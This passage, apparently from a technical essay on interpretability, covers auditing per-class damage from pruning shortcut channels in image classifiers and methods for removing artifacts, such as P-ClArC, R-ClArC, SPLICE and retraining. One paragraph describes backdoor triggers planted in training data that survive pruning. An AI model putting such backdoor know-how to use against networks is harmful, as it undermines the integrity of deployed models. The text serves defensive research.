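This evidence is much less convincing when the class is the worst of 1,000. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005, and the p-value for pumas is far above that. A class with 50 images and no gains needs 15 losses to pass, since 2⁻¹⁵ is about 0.00003 and 2⁻¹⁴ is above the threshold. Under this rule, ImageNet's validation set is therefore too small to confirm a drop of less than 30 points in any one class.

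There are three ways around this. The first is to use the inverse search to shorten the list of classes to test. With ten classes chosen beforehand, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005, and the puma result passes easily. The search should then use training images, so that the validation images don't influence the choice. The second is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds more of the real cases but allows a small share of false alarms. It sorts the 1,000 probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the probability is no greater than 0.05 · k ÷ 1,000, and flags every class up to that position. On average, at most 5 per cent of the flagged classes are false alarms. If twenty classes each lost ten images and gained none, each would have a probability of about 0.00098. The limit at position 20 is 0.001, so all twenty would be flagged, although none would pass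 the Bonferroni threshold. The third is to use more test images per class, which helps a great deal.

Each scene class in Zhou and colleagues' study had 200 images. With 365 classes, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00014, which a class meets if it loses 13 images and gains none, a drop of 6.5 points. "Youth hostel" lost a net 46 images. Chance does not plausibly explain a loss that large, even though Zhou and colleagues picked the bed channel as a striking example.

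Fifty images are enough to detect severe damage. In Zhang's experiment, removing 70 per cent of the weights without retraining cut accuracy on "American alligator" from 92 to 48 per cent, or from 46 correct images to 24. The intact network had only four images wrong, so at most four can have gone from wrong to right. Even then, there were 26 losses and 4 gains. The probability of so many losses by chance is about 0.00003, which remains significant after correcting for 1,000 classes. Restoring only the removed weights in the part of the network that had supported the alligator class brought accuracy back to 92 per cent, which is better evidence of real damage than any significance test.

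Removal may have harmed a class even if its measured loss isn't statistically significant. With 50 images of a class, a true loss of 10 points will usually go undetected. Recording margins as well as accuracy would reveal some of the harm that accuracy misses.

### An audit before pruning

For the twenty channels of the safe test, these methods fit together in the following order.

1. **Inverse search.** Run it on training images for each of the twenty channels. Write down the classes in which a channel has high relevance, and sort them by whether the heatmaps point to lettering or to part of the object. For channel 361 this list would include "puma" and "spiderweb" as the classes at risk of collateral damage.

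2. **Class accuracy drops.** Zero all twenty channels together, after batch normalisation, and run the network on held-out images of every class. Record losses, gains and changes in margin. Test the classes from the inverse search against their own, milder threshold, and the remaining classes with a correction for their full number.

3. **Inspection of the worst classes.** Look at the images that the network lost. If the whistles it lost all carry watermarks, paint the watermarks out and run the intact network again. Whistles that it then gets wrong depended on the watermark, and their loss is not collateral damage. Whistles that it still gets right had enough other evidence, so zeroing must have taken some of that away too. For pumas, one can make a prediction of the kind that *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* recommends: if the channels matter because they detect whiskers,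 pumas with clearly visible whiskers should lose more margin than pumas photographed from behind.

4. **Random-channel control.** Repeat the second step with random sets of twenty channels from the same layer, matched for activity. From each set, keep the largest class drop and the number of classes flagged. The worst of 1,000 classes will look bad for a random set too, so comparing worst with worst removes that advantage. If the watermark channels do more damage than nearly all the random sets, other classes depend on them unusually heavily. If they do about the same, then losing any twenty channels costs this network about that much, and the pumas are no less lost for it.

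## Why one channel serves a shortcut in one class and a valid feature in another

Channel 361 helps the network recognise watermarked safes and, judging by the heatmaps, pumas with visible whiskers. Later layers weight the channel differently for each class, so zeroing it affects each class differently. A short calculation shows which classes are likely to lose predictions, but not why lettering and whiskers share a channel.

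### What zeroing takes from each class

The effect is easiest to calculate when a single linear layer turns the channels into logits. ResNets end this way. The network averages each final channel over all positions, and the last layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Let a be a channel's average on one photograph and w_y its weight for class y. The channel then contributes w_y · a to the logit of y and w_j · a to the logit of a rival class j. Zeroing removes both contributions, so the margin of y over j changes by

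−(w_y − w_j) · a

Suppose the channel has a = 2 on a photograph of a watermarked safe and also on one of a puma.

| Photograph | Margin before | Weight difference | Change | Margin after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | still correct |
| Puma | 2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | wrong |

The channel supports both the safe and puma predictions, but only the puma prediction depends on it. Zeroing the channel changes a prediction when (w_y − w_j) · a is larger than the margin, so the classes at risk are those with strong activation, a large weight difference and a small margin. A puma image with a margin of 5 would still be classified correctly after the same reduction.

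The margin has to be checked against every rival, not just the closest one. Suppose the channel's weights are 1.5 for "puma", 1.4 for "lynx" and 0.2 for "impala", and that in another photograph "puma" leads "lynx" by 2 and "impala" by 2.5. With a = 2, zeroing the channel lowers the lead over "lynx" only to 1.8, because both scores fall by nearly the same amount. The lead over "impala" falls to −0.1, so the network predicts "impala". If a class has a lower weight than its rival, zeroing the channel increases its margin over that rival, which could explain why some classes improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed a channel.

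The product w_y · a is also the relevance the plain LRP rule assigns the channel for class y in this last layer. The change in margin therefore depends on the channel's relevance for two classes, but an inverse search computes relevance only for the true class. In the example, the channel has a relevance of 3.0 for "puma", which looks important, but 2.8 for "lynx", so it does little to separate the two classes.

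When several channels feed the linear layer, their effects add up. If zeroing each of twenty channels lowered a puma's margin of 2 by 0.15, zeroing all twenty would lower it by 3 and change the prediction, although none of them would look important alone.

The formula is only approximate for the safe network, where three more convolutional layers and three fully connected ones come after features.30. There the weight difference gives way to a slope g_p, the rate at which the margin changes with the channel's value at position p:

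change in margin ≈ −Σ g_p · a_p, summed over all positions

This first-order estimate assumes that the slopes stay constant as the channel's activation a falls to zero, which may not hold in a network with ReLUs. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, a − 1). At a = 2 its slope is 1, so the estimate predicts that zeroing the channel will lower its output by 2, but the output only falls from 1 to 0. Another neuron outputs max(0, 1 − a). Its slope at a = 2 is 0, so the estimate predicts no change, but zeroing the channel raises its output from 0 to 1. The estimate can help to shortlist classes, but finding out which predictions are wrong requires running the network with the channel zeroed.

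### Similar responses with opposite effects

The four button and key channels that Achtibat and colleagues examined show how differently classes can use similar activations. They grouped the channels of features.40 by how similarly they activate on sets of example images, and found channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 this way. Someone who saw only the activations might merge the four as copies of one "button" detector.

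But the round-button channels, 7 and 94, counted for "remote control" and against "laptop", while the keyboard channel, 357, did the reverse. All four have similar values of a in the margin formula but different weight differences. If the same signs hold under zeroing, removing channel 7 would lower a remote control's margin over "laptop" and raise a laptop's margin over "remote control".

Achtibat and colleagues illustrated the pattern with individual photographs and did not zero these channels. Their examples are good evidence that the same response can support one class and oppose another, but they don't show how many predictions depend on that response.

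### Three causes of sharing

Two classes sometimes share a channel because they share a visual feature that is valid evidence for only one of them. Thin white strokes, for example, are a shortcut when they form a watermark on an image of a safe, but valid evidence when they are a puma's whiskers. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues) gives the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Stripes are a shortcut for "horse" but one of the best ways to recognise a zebra.

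A channel can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) looked for such overlap in the language model Gemma-2-2B by listing the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. Of the units on at least one list, about 38 per cent were on all four. This figure probably overstates polysemanticity, since a unit that responds to all four parts of speech may be responding to something all words share.

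The third cause is that a network can represent a feature as a combination of channels. At each position, a layer with 512 channels produces 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature can correspond to a direction in that space, so it changes many channels at once. If two features often occur together in the training images, their directions may overlap.

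Suppose the directions for a watermark and for a steel door both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Someone removes the watermark direction from a photograph that contains only the door. A class that reads the door feature along its own direction then receives

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

of the original signal. The photograph never had a watermark, but it loses 36 per cent of its evidence for the door.

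It is unclear which cause applies to channel 361. Lettering, whiskers and webs all contain thin white strokes, so a shared visual feature is the simplest explanation, but a few example images can't rule out separate sensitivities to letters and to whiskers. One could test this by showing the classifier plain white lines on a grey background. If the channel responds, it detects strokes in general.

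### When removing one direction damages another

Methods that suppress an artifact's direction often assume that images without the artifact do not vary along that direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested this assumption in a ResNet18 that distinguished two classes of computer-generated birds. They had added a green box to a third of one class's training images and relabelled those images as the other class, so the network learned to predict the other class whenever the box was present. They estimated the box's direction from pairs of images with and without it, then measured 500 clean images along that direction.

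Images without the box varied considerably in how high they scored along the direction. Birds of the class that the network associated with the box scored high, so suppressing the direction pushed them towards the wrong class. The box looks nothing like a bird, so the overlap must have come from the shared label.

A second test, on a skin-lesion classifier, gave a similar result for a different reason. The direction for bright reflections also responded strongly to clean pictures with pale skin or white patches, which do look like reflections, so this case is closer to the whiskers example.

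Part of the variation may come from errors in the estimated directions. The average cosine between the estimated direction and the change the artifact caused in an image was 0.82 for the box and 0.62 for reflections, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the box can also hide the bird's beak, so the difference between paired images may include the effect of the missing beak. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

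Estimated directions also go wrong for a mathematical reason. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied methods that train a second classifier, called a probe, to detect an unwanted concept and then remove the direction the probe uses. Their proof starts from conditions that favour the probe, in which the concept and the main task have separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates are enough to detect it perfectly.

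Even then, a probe trained to maximise its margin will also use the task's coordinates if they help separate the examples closest to its decision boundary. Using them doesn't make the probe more accurate, but it moves those examples further from the boundary, which increases the margin.

In a two-coordinate example, the main classifier uses only the sign of the task coordinate and ignores the concept. The probe should use only the concept coordinate, but it learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), with the task coordinate first. Removing that direction therefore also changes the task coordinate, which can flip its sign and change the main classifier's prediction.

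| Example | Task coordinate before | Concept coordinate before | Task coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept | 1 | 2 | −0.32 |
| Without the concept | 1 | −2 | 1.60 |

The main classifier treated both examples alike before the removal. Afterwards it misclassifies the first, so a classifier that did not use the concept now depends on it. Repeating the procedure with new probes can eventually destroy all the information in the representation.

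Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on text classifiers that had not learned to use the concept being removed, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, although a correct removal would have left it unchanged.

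The proof doesn't cover the safe test, which zeroed channels without training a probe. But the experiment gives strong reason not to treat every fall in accuracy as evidence that a classifier used the removed concept.

Backdoors may also share neurons with normal features. A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in the training data so that a chosen trigger makes the network predict a chosen class. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in networks whose neurons communicate by pulses, then pruned the least active neurons until accuracy on clean data had fallen by about four percentage points. The trigger still worked, and in three of the six combinations of network and dataset it worked as well as before. They attribute this to the networks having learned the trigger with neurons they also use for clean data. They did not locate those neurons,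 so the result shows only that the trigger did not depend on the least active ones.

### What finer features can separate

If a channel mixes several features, a researcher could try to remove one of them and leave the rest of the channel alone. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for this. They are small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature k has a direction d_k and an activation z_k. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) analyses a version of removal that subtracts z_k · d_k from the layer's activations.

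When a linear layer follows, this changes the margin of class y over rival j by

−z_k · (W_y − W_j) · d_k

where W_y and W_j are the lists of weights that the two classes give to all the channels. Zeroing a channel is the special case in which d_k points along that channel's axis.

Suppose a polysemantic channel has the value 2 on the safe because of lettering and 2 on the puma because of whiskers, and an autoencoder has learned a separate feature for each. The lettering feature has z = 0 on the puma, so removing it leaves the puma's margin at 2. An autoencoder can also separate overlapping directions in principle, because its directions don't have to be at right angles. The door in the earlier example could keep its whole signal if the autoencoder assigned all of it to the door feature.

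Features that occur together are hard to separate. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break narrow autoencoders, which have few features to assign. If every safe in the data had a watermark, no one could tell the two features apart from the activations alone. The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the training run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that one autoencoder's feature may be split over several features in another, so removing a single feature may remove only part of what the researcher intended.

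Experiments on language models give mixed evidence that finer features reduce side effects. Fereidouni and colleagues removed concepts both from a model's original units and from autoencoder features. They scored each removal by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others, and did the same for the model's confidence. When they zeroed the selected units or features completely, as in the safe example, the autoencoder features scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons of accuracy but in only 4 of 20 comparisons of confidence. When they instead reduced each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, so that a probability of 0.75 left a quarter of the activation, the autoencoder features scored higher in 38 of 40 comparisons across both measures. One possible reason for the mixed result under full zeroing is that concepts still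 shared some features. For parts of speech, one of the autoencoders reduced the overlap only from about 38 to 18 per cent.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found more selective effects. In one task, removing nine chosen features cut a language model's accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing sets of nine features that were about as active left it at 93.6 per cent on average. But some features recurred across tasks, so removing them could harm more than one.

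Comparisons between autoencoders are less reliable. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, includes one that measures whether removing features harms the intended class more than others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated that test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021, so small differences between autoencoders could easily be noise. With 500 removed, scores got worse as the autoencoders trained longer, which suggests that the test measures something other than their quality.

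*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurred the areas around the patches where eight selected features were active. This changed 22.0 per cent of predictions, while blurring random areas of the same size changed 4.5 per cent. The features evidently marked important parts of the aircraft, but blurring removes everything in an area, so the test gives little evidence about the side effects of removing a single feature.

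Another approach tries to prevent overlap during training. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (Gong, Yang and Tang, 2025) adds a penalty that pushes a layer's filters towards right angles, so that weakening the channels for one class disturbs the others less. It reports little loss of accuracy on the remaining classes. But the method was designed to make a network forget whole classes, and it requires training with the penalty from the start. Filters at right angles can also still be active together. For example, if one filter responds only to the first of two inputs and another only to the second, both channels will always be active together if the two inputs are always large at the same time.

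None of these methods helps when two classes use the same visual feature. ImageNet has a "menu" class, and lettering is good evidence for a menu. Suppose an autoencoder had a perfect lettering feature that did not respond to whiskers, webs or anything else. Removing it would eliminate the shortcut for watermarked safes, but also valid evidence for menus. To preserve that evidence, a correction would have to depend on what else is in the picture or which class the network is about to predict.

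## Removing the shortcut while sparing the other classes

Corrections narrower than pruning can leave the classification of most photographs unchanged, but unlike pruning, they require additional resources, such as labelled examples of the artifact or a detector for it. Retraining, by contrast, can change any part of the network.

### Pruning the channels

Pruning needs only the list of channels. It makes sense when the per-class audit finds no serious loss, or when the classes that lose accuracy will never appear in use, such as pumas for a network that sorts household goods.

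If nobody has identified the artifact, a researcher could prune the channels that contribute almost nothing on images checked to be clean, since an unnoticed shortcut may depend on them. The clean images have to cover every class. If they include many safes and few pumas, a whisker channel will look unused and be pruned. Pruning would also leave a channel like 361 in place, because clean pumas use it, and the watermark could still affect the classifier's output through that channel.

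### Projecting out a direction

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, removes a direction instead of a channel. The researcher takes images of one class, some with the artifact and some without, and estimates the direction v in which the artifact shifts a layer's activations. An extra layer then applies

corrected a = a − v · (vᵀ(a − z))

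where a is the list of activations, v has length 1, and z is the average activation of the images without the artifact. The term vᵀ(a − z) is a single number, the distance between the image and the clean average along v. If a watermarked safe scores 7 along v and the clean average is 2, the formula subtracts 5 units of v. Every image ends up with a score of 2.

Setting every image's score along v to 2 is harmless if the network encodes everything else at right angles to v, because clean images would all score about 2 anyway and hardly change. But if whiskers give a puma a score of 4, the projection removes 2 units of evidence for puma. If an image scored 0, the projection adds 2 units of a feature the image lacks.

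The word "class" in the method's name refers to the artifact and the images used to estimate v, which are both specific to one class. Delzer and Bender explain that the artifact is correlated with the class, so a direction estimated from all classes would mix the watermark with the safe itself. The projection still applies to all classes, because every photograph passes through the extra layer.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tests P-ClArC on a VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet classes. One artifact was the mannequin head in many photographs of stoles. Scores were scaled so that each image's largest logit had size 1. Adding the artifact's direction to the activations of every image in a middle layer lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. Projecting out this direction returned the scores to 0.87 and 0.11. This is a weak test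 of the repair because the same direction was used to add and remove the artifact. Without the added artifact, projection changed the average scores by at most 0.03, but an average over 100 classes can hide a large loss in one of them.

P-ClArC needs labelled images with and without the artifact, but no training. Before applying it, a researcher can measure how much the activations of each class's clean images vary along v. If they vary little, global projection is a reasonable choice. In the bird and skin-lesion images that Bareeva and colleagues measured, the activations varied widely.

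### Making the removal more precise

One way to reduce the damage is to estimate a better direction. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimate the directions of many labelled concepts together and penalise overlap between them:

loss = error of the directions + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a vector of length 1 giving one concept's direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosine between every pair. I is the identity matrix. The penalty is therefore the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 add 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, because each pair appears twice. If α is too large, the directions end up at right angles but no longer represent their concepts.

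To test this, they trained a VGG-16 to recognise blond hair in portraits. They added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the blond training images and 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so that the two artifacts were correlated. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction with P-ClArC improved accuracy slightly when every test image had a timestamp but clearly lowered it on clean images. Removing the disentangled direction worked well on both sets of images. The accuracies appear only in a plot, and the experiment covers one network and one planted shortcut.

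The method protects only concepts that someone has labelled. For the watermark channels, that would mean labelling whiskers, webs and anything else the audit finds. It also cannot fully separate features that really overlap in the network. Suppose the watermark shifts the activations by (1, 0) and the safe's door shifts them by (0.6, 0.8). The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the door's shift, so removing it leaves that shift unchanged. But the watermark's shift becomes (0.36, 0.48), which is 60 per cent of its original length and points in the same direction as the door's.

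SPLICE, from Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, avoids this with a slanted projection P that satisfies two conditions:

P · Cov(a, artifact) = 0

P · Cov(a, task) = Cov(a, task)

SPLICE projects the activations so that Cov(a, artifact), their covariance with the presence of the artifact, becomes zero. No linear classifier can then detect the artifact. The projection also preserves Cov(a, task), the covariance between the activations and the labels that the network should predict. Of all the projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least.

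If the two shifts in the example stand for the two covariances, the projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.75x₂, x₂). This moves the watermark to (0, 0) and leaves the door at (0.6, 0.8). It also changes other features. For example, a whisker feature at (0, 1) becomes (0.75, 1), so it gains a first component.

Three things limit SPLICE's use on the safe network. Later layers are not linear, so they may still detect a watermark that no linear classifier can. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and features.30 is a middle layer. A layer summarised by 512 channel averages has only 512 dimensions, and the covariances with 1,000 class labels could span all of them. In that case, no projection could remove the watermark and preserve every covariance, so the researcher would have to choose which classes to protect.

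The evidence for SPLICE comes mainly from text. Holsteg and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from the language model Llama 2 7B while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Before SPLICE, each one-unit increase in stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. After SPLICE, it multiplied them by 0.79. The factor for factual gender rose from 15.71 to 24.27, whereas LEACE, a similar method without the second condition, lowered it to 12.14. SPLICE evidently protected the factual information, though it also changed how strongly the model used it. In their only test on images, the researchers applied the projection to the pixels of portraits and compared the results by eye.

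They also prove that if the final linear layer is refitted afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), any two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions, so the second condition makes no difference. SPLICE is therefore worth considering mainly when the rest of the network will stay frozen.

A shortcut may also occupy several directions. Chormai and colleagues divided the evidence for "basketball" into four parts and gave each part a subspace of several directions. Projecting out a whole subspace would remove more of a watermark than projecting out a single direction, but it would also remove more of whatever else the subspace encodes.

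### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues keep the projection but apply it to fewer images. Their method, R-ClArC (reactive ClArC), runs the network once and checks a condition. If the condition holds, it applies the projection and reruns the later layers. Otherwise it keeps the original prediction. They tested two conditions, separately and together. One holds when the network predicts a class on a list of affected classes, and the other holds when a detector finds the artifact.

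The class condition guarantees that no unlisted class loses a correct prediction. If "safe" is the only class on the list, for example, an image of a puma that the network already classifies correctly never triggers the projection. The guarantee covers fewer classes as the list grows, and for channel 361 the list would also have to include "whistle", "mop" and the other classes in which the network uses the lettering.

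A class condition can also miss the images that need correcting. Suppose a watermark on a photograph of a toaster adds 3 to the "safe" logit and 4 to the "carton" logit, and the list contains only "safe".

| Class | Logit with the watermark | Logit after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 5 | 5 |
| Safe | 6 | 3 |
| Carton | 7 | 3 |

Projection would correct the prediction, but the network predicts "carton", which isn't on the list, so nothing happens.

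The artifact condition doesn't depend on the predicted class, but its detector makes mistakes. If 2 per cent of 10,000 photographs have a watermark, and the detector finds 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the clean ones, it flags 180 watermarked photographs and 490 clean ones. Nearly three quarters of the corrections would then be applied to clean photographs. A detector that measures the score along v would also tend to flag the clean images that the projection harms most, such as pumas with prominent whiskers.

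In their first experiment, Bareeva and colleagues used the computer-generated birds with the green box. The box made the network predict class 1 for birds of class 0. The class condition was met when the network predicted class 1. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| When the projection applies | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, box | VGG16, clean | VGG16, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.8 | 12.1 | 98.8 | 27.3 |
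| Always (P-ClArC) | 40.1 | 100.0 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Class 1 predicted | 40.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| Box detected | 97.6 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 3.0 |
| Both | 97.6 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 27.3 |

On ResNet18, global projection raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1 to 100 per cent, but accuracy on clean images was 40.1 per cent. The reported percentages fit a test set of 200 images, 100 from each class, with the box on 33 birds of class 0. On that test set, a network that put every bird in class 0 would get the same two scores, because it would be right on all 33 images with the box and on 67 of the 167 clean ones. Bareeva and colleagues note that global projection often changed predictions of class 1 to class 0.

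This also explains why the class condition didn't help. Every correctly classified bird of class 1 met the condition, and the projection then moved it to class 0. With only two classes, the affected class makes up at least half the data, so the guarantee for unlisted classes helps little.

Detecting the box worked much better, with 97.6 per cent accuracy on clean images and 97.0 per cent on images with the box. Still, if the projection always leads to class 0, this correction is equivalent to assigning every bird with a detected box to class 0, which is always correct in this test. Class 1 birds with a box would show whether the repaired network still recognises the bird, but the reported scores indicate that the test included none.

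VGG16 failed in the opposite way. After global projection, it scored 59.9 per cent on clean images and 0 with the box, as a network that put every bird in class 1 would. The class-conditional version couldn't help. Images that the box had pushed into class 1 met the condition, but they stayed in class 1 after projection. The few that the network already put in class 0 didn't meet the condition and stayed correct. Accuracy therefore remained at 27.3 per cent with the box and, for the same reason, at 98.8 per cent on clean images. The failure can't be due to images missing the condition, since projecting every image did even worse. The likely causes are a poorly estimated direction or a backdoor that uses more than one direction.

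The second experiment used ten classes of birds. Ten background objects appeared only in class 0, in half of its training images. The class condition was met when the model predicted class 0. The third experiment used images of skin lesions with three natural artifacts (band-aids, skin markers and reflections). Each artifact was linked to one or two diagnoses, and those diagnoses formed the class condition. Bareeva and colleagues also made a version of the skin test set with a reflection added to every image. The table again shows accuracy in per cent.

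| When the projection applies | Ten objects, clean (ResNet18) | Skin, clean (ResNet18) | Skin, added reflection (ResNet18) | Skin, added reflection (VGG16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.3 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 20.1 |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 3.6 | 61.0 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| Affected class predicted | 93.3 | 83.3 | 59.5 | 47.7 |
| Artifact detected | 92.6 | 83.0 | 46.2 | 27.6 |
| Both | 93.3 | 83.0 | 50.3 | 27.4 |

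Removing ten directions from every image reduced the bird classifier's accuracy to 3.6 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. The reported scores suggest that the classifier then put almost every image in class 0. If so, the 93.3 per cent accuracy of the class-conditional version isn't surprising, because that version changed only images already in class 0, and the projection would have left them there. The correction did no harm, but the accuracies don't show whether it helped.

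The skin results are better evidence. On ResNet18, the class-conditional version kept the clean accuracy of 83.3 per cent and raised accuracy on images with added reflections from 50.1 to 59.5 per cent. Global projection did worse than no correction on both measures. On VGG16, global projection worked best on the images with added reflections, raising accuracy from 20.1 to 56.8 percent, because all of them needed correcting. The artifact condition reached only 27.6 per cent, which Bareeva and colleagues attribute to conditions that failed to trigger. That is about a fifth of the gain from global projection, so if the detected images were otherwise like the rest, the detector found only about a fifth of the reflections.

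In a third network, EfficientNet-B0, even a narrow correction ruined accuracy on the class it was meant to repair. The class-conditional version lowered accuracy on images with the ten background objects from 97.0 to 0 per cent, and all of those images belonged to class 0. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 83.4 per cent, and given the guarantee, all of that loss must also have come from class 0.

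A class condition suits a network that has many classes when the artifact affects only a few of them. It requires a list of the affected classes and a direction that works. An artifact condition is better when the artifact affects many classes and is easy to detect, like a green box. Requiring both conditions protects clean images best but corrects only the images that meet both.

### Cutting the link to one class

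A researcher can also leave the activations alone and edit only one class's weights. Each class has its own weights in the last linear layer, so setting the "safe" class's weight for the watermark channel to zero doesn't change any other class's logit.

Suppose a lettering channel adds 2 units to the margin of "safe" over "toaster" on a watermarked image of a safe, and 4 units to the margin of "menu" over "envelope" on a photograph of a menu.

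| Photograph | Margin before | Margin after pruning | Margin after editing only the weight for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked safe | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Menu | 3 | −1 | 3 |

Both corrections remove the watermark's support for "safe", but only pruning makes the network misclassify the menu.

The edit can be limited further to contributions that raise the "safe" logit. It then never increases that logit, so only images of safes can lose a correct prediction. These include images of unwatermarked safes on which the channel detects something legitimate, such as white numerals on the dial.

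The same idea works for a direction v. The researcher subtracts from the logit of "safe" the amount

(wᵀv) · vᵀ(a − z)

where w is the list of weights for "safe". This is P-ClArC applied to one logit.

The edit is harder in the middle of a network, because all classes share the weights that follow. One could run the photograph twice, once normally and once with the watermark channels set to zero, then take the "safe" logit from the zeroed run and the other 999 from the normal run. But zeroing may lower every logit by, say, 3 units. Only the "safe" logit would include that drop, so it would lose 3 units relative to every other class for reasons unrelated to the lettering. Zeroing random sets of channels would show how large the drop usually is.

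Training can also weaken the link for chosen classes. RR-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender describe, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = classification error + λ · (slope of m · logits along v)²

The slope is the rate at which the weighted sum of the logits changes as the activations move along the artifact's direction. The list m contains one weight per class. If "safe" has weight 1 and every other class has weight 0, training reduces the watermark's effect on "safe" without directly targeting its effect on "menu".

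If all classes had equal weights, the penalty could be zero even when the watermark affected the logits. For example, if the watermark raised one logit at a rate of 2 and lowered another at the same rate, the slopes would cancel. Setting each weight randomly to −1 or 1 prevents them from always cancelling.

Editing the last layer needs no training data and is the natural choice when the same feature is a shortcut for one class and good evidence for another. RR-ClArC suits shortcuts that the last layer can't isolate, but it needs labelled examples of the artifact and further training. It also gives a weaker guarantee that the other classes will be spared, because the classes share the weights that training changes.

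### Retraining

Retraining, unlike a fixed projection, gives the network a chance to rely on other evidence. Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to training images of all classes, so that the artifact no longer predicts any one class, and then continues training. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applies this method to the VGG-16 and compares the result with a copy trained for the same ten epochs on unmodified images. The corrected network was clearly more accurate than the copy when every validation image carried the Chinese watermark from "carton", and no less accurate on the ordinary images. For a small watermark from "garbage truck", the two networks hardly differed.

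Other methods rebalance the data. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equally many images from every combination of class and artifact. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that retraining the last layer on clean images recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shortcut. But the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with and without a watermark, make 2,000 groups. If the smallest group has three images, the balanced set has three per group, or 6,000 in total. If a group is empty, DFR can't be used without modification.

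Group DRO keeps all the images but gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. It also needs images from every group, while Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) can work when some are missing. CFKD uses a generative model to change each training image just enough to alter the network's prediction, and a person or a trusted model then judges whether the object changed. If only the watermark changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with the original label. This takes a lot of work when there are many classes, because each image could be changed into any of the other classes.

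In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD, DFR and Group DRO under deliberately difficult conditions: little data, a shortcut strongly correlated with the label, and validation images with the same correlation. The first three methods, which use explanations of the network's decisions, generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. R-ClArC was too recent to include, so the study doesn't show how conditional correction compares with retraining.

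They also found that most of the methods need labels marking which images contain the artifact. Grouping heatmaps automatically, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for the horses, did not reliably produce these labels when the feature was complex or the rare groups were very small. The validation sets also had too few rare images to choose settings reliably, because tuning λ on five unwatermarked safes, for example, mostly fits noise.

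Retraining is the best choice when the network has barely learned to recognise the object without the artifact, because a projection can't add features the network hasn't learned. But retraining can affect any class, and Bareeva and colleagues warn that it can strengthen unlabelled shortcuts, so the audit has to cover every class again, with an otherwise identical retrained copy as the control.

### An acceptance test for any correction

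A correction should pass three tests on images that played no part in designing it, with limits set beforehand.

The first test measures reliance on the artifact. The researcher pastes the watermark onto clean photographs of other classes and counts how many predictions change to an affected class, then paints it out of watermarked photographs of safes and counts how many correct predictions are lost. If the removal worked, both counts should be close to those for a placebo edit. A drop in relevance isn't enough to show this. In the VGG16 with the green box, the class-conditional correction cut the share of relevance inside the box from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent, but accuracy on those images stayed at 27.3 per cent.

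The second is accuracy on safes without a watermark. A successful correction may lower accuracy on the ordinary validation set, because the classifier no longer uses the watermark to recognize any watermarked safes there.

The third is the largest drop in any other class, measured with the per-class audit. Classes that share the shortcut, such as "whistle", also need the second test.

With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

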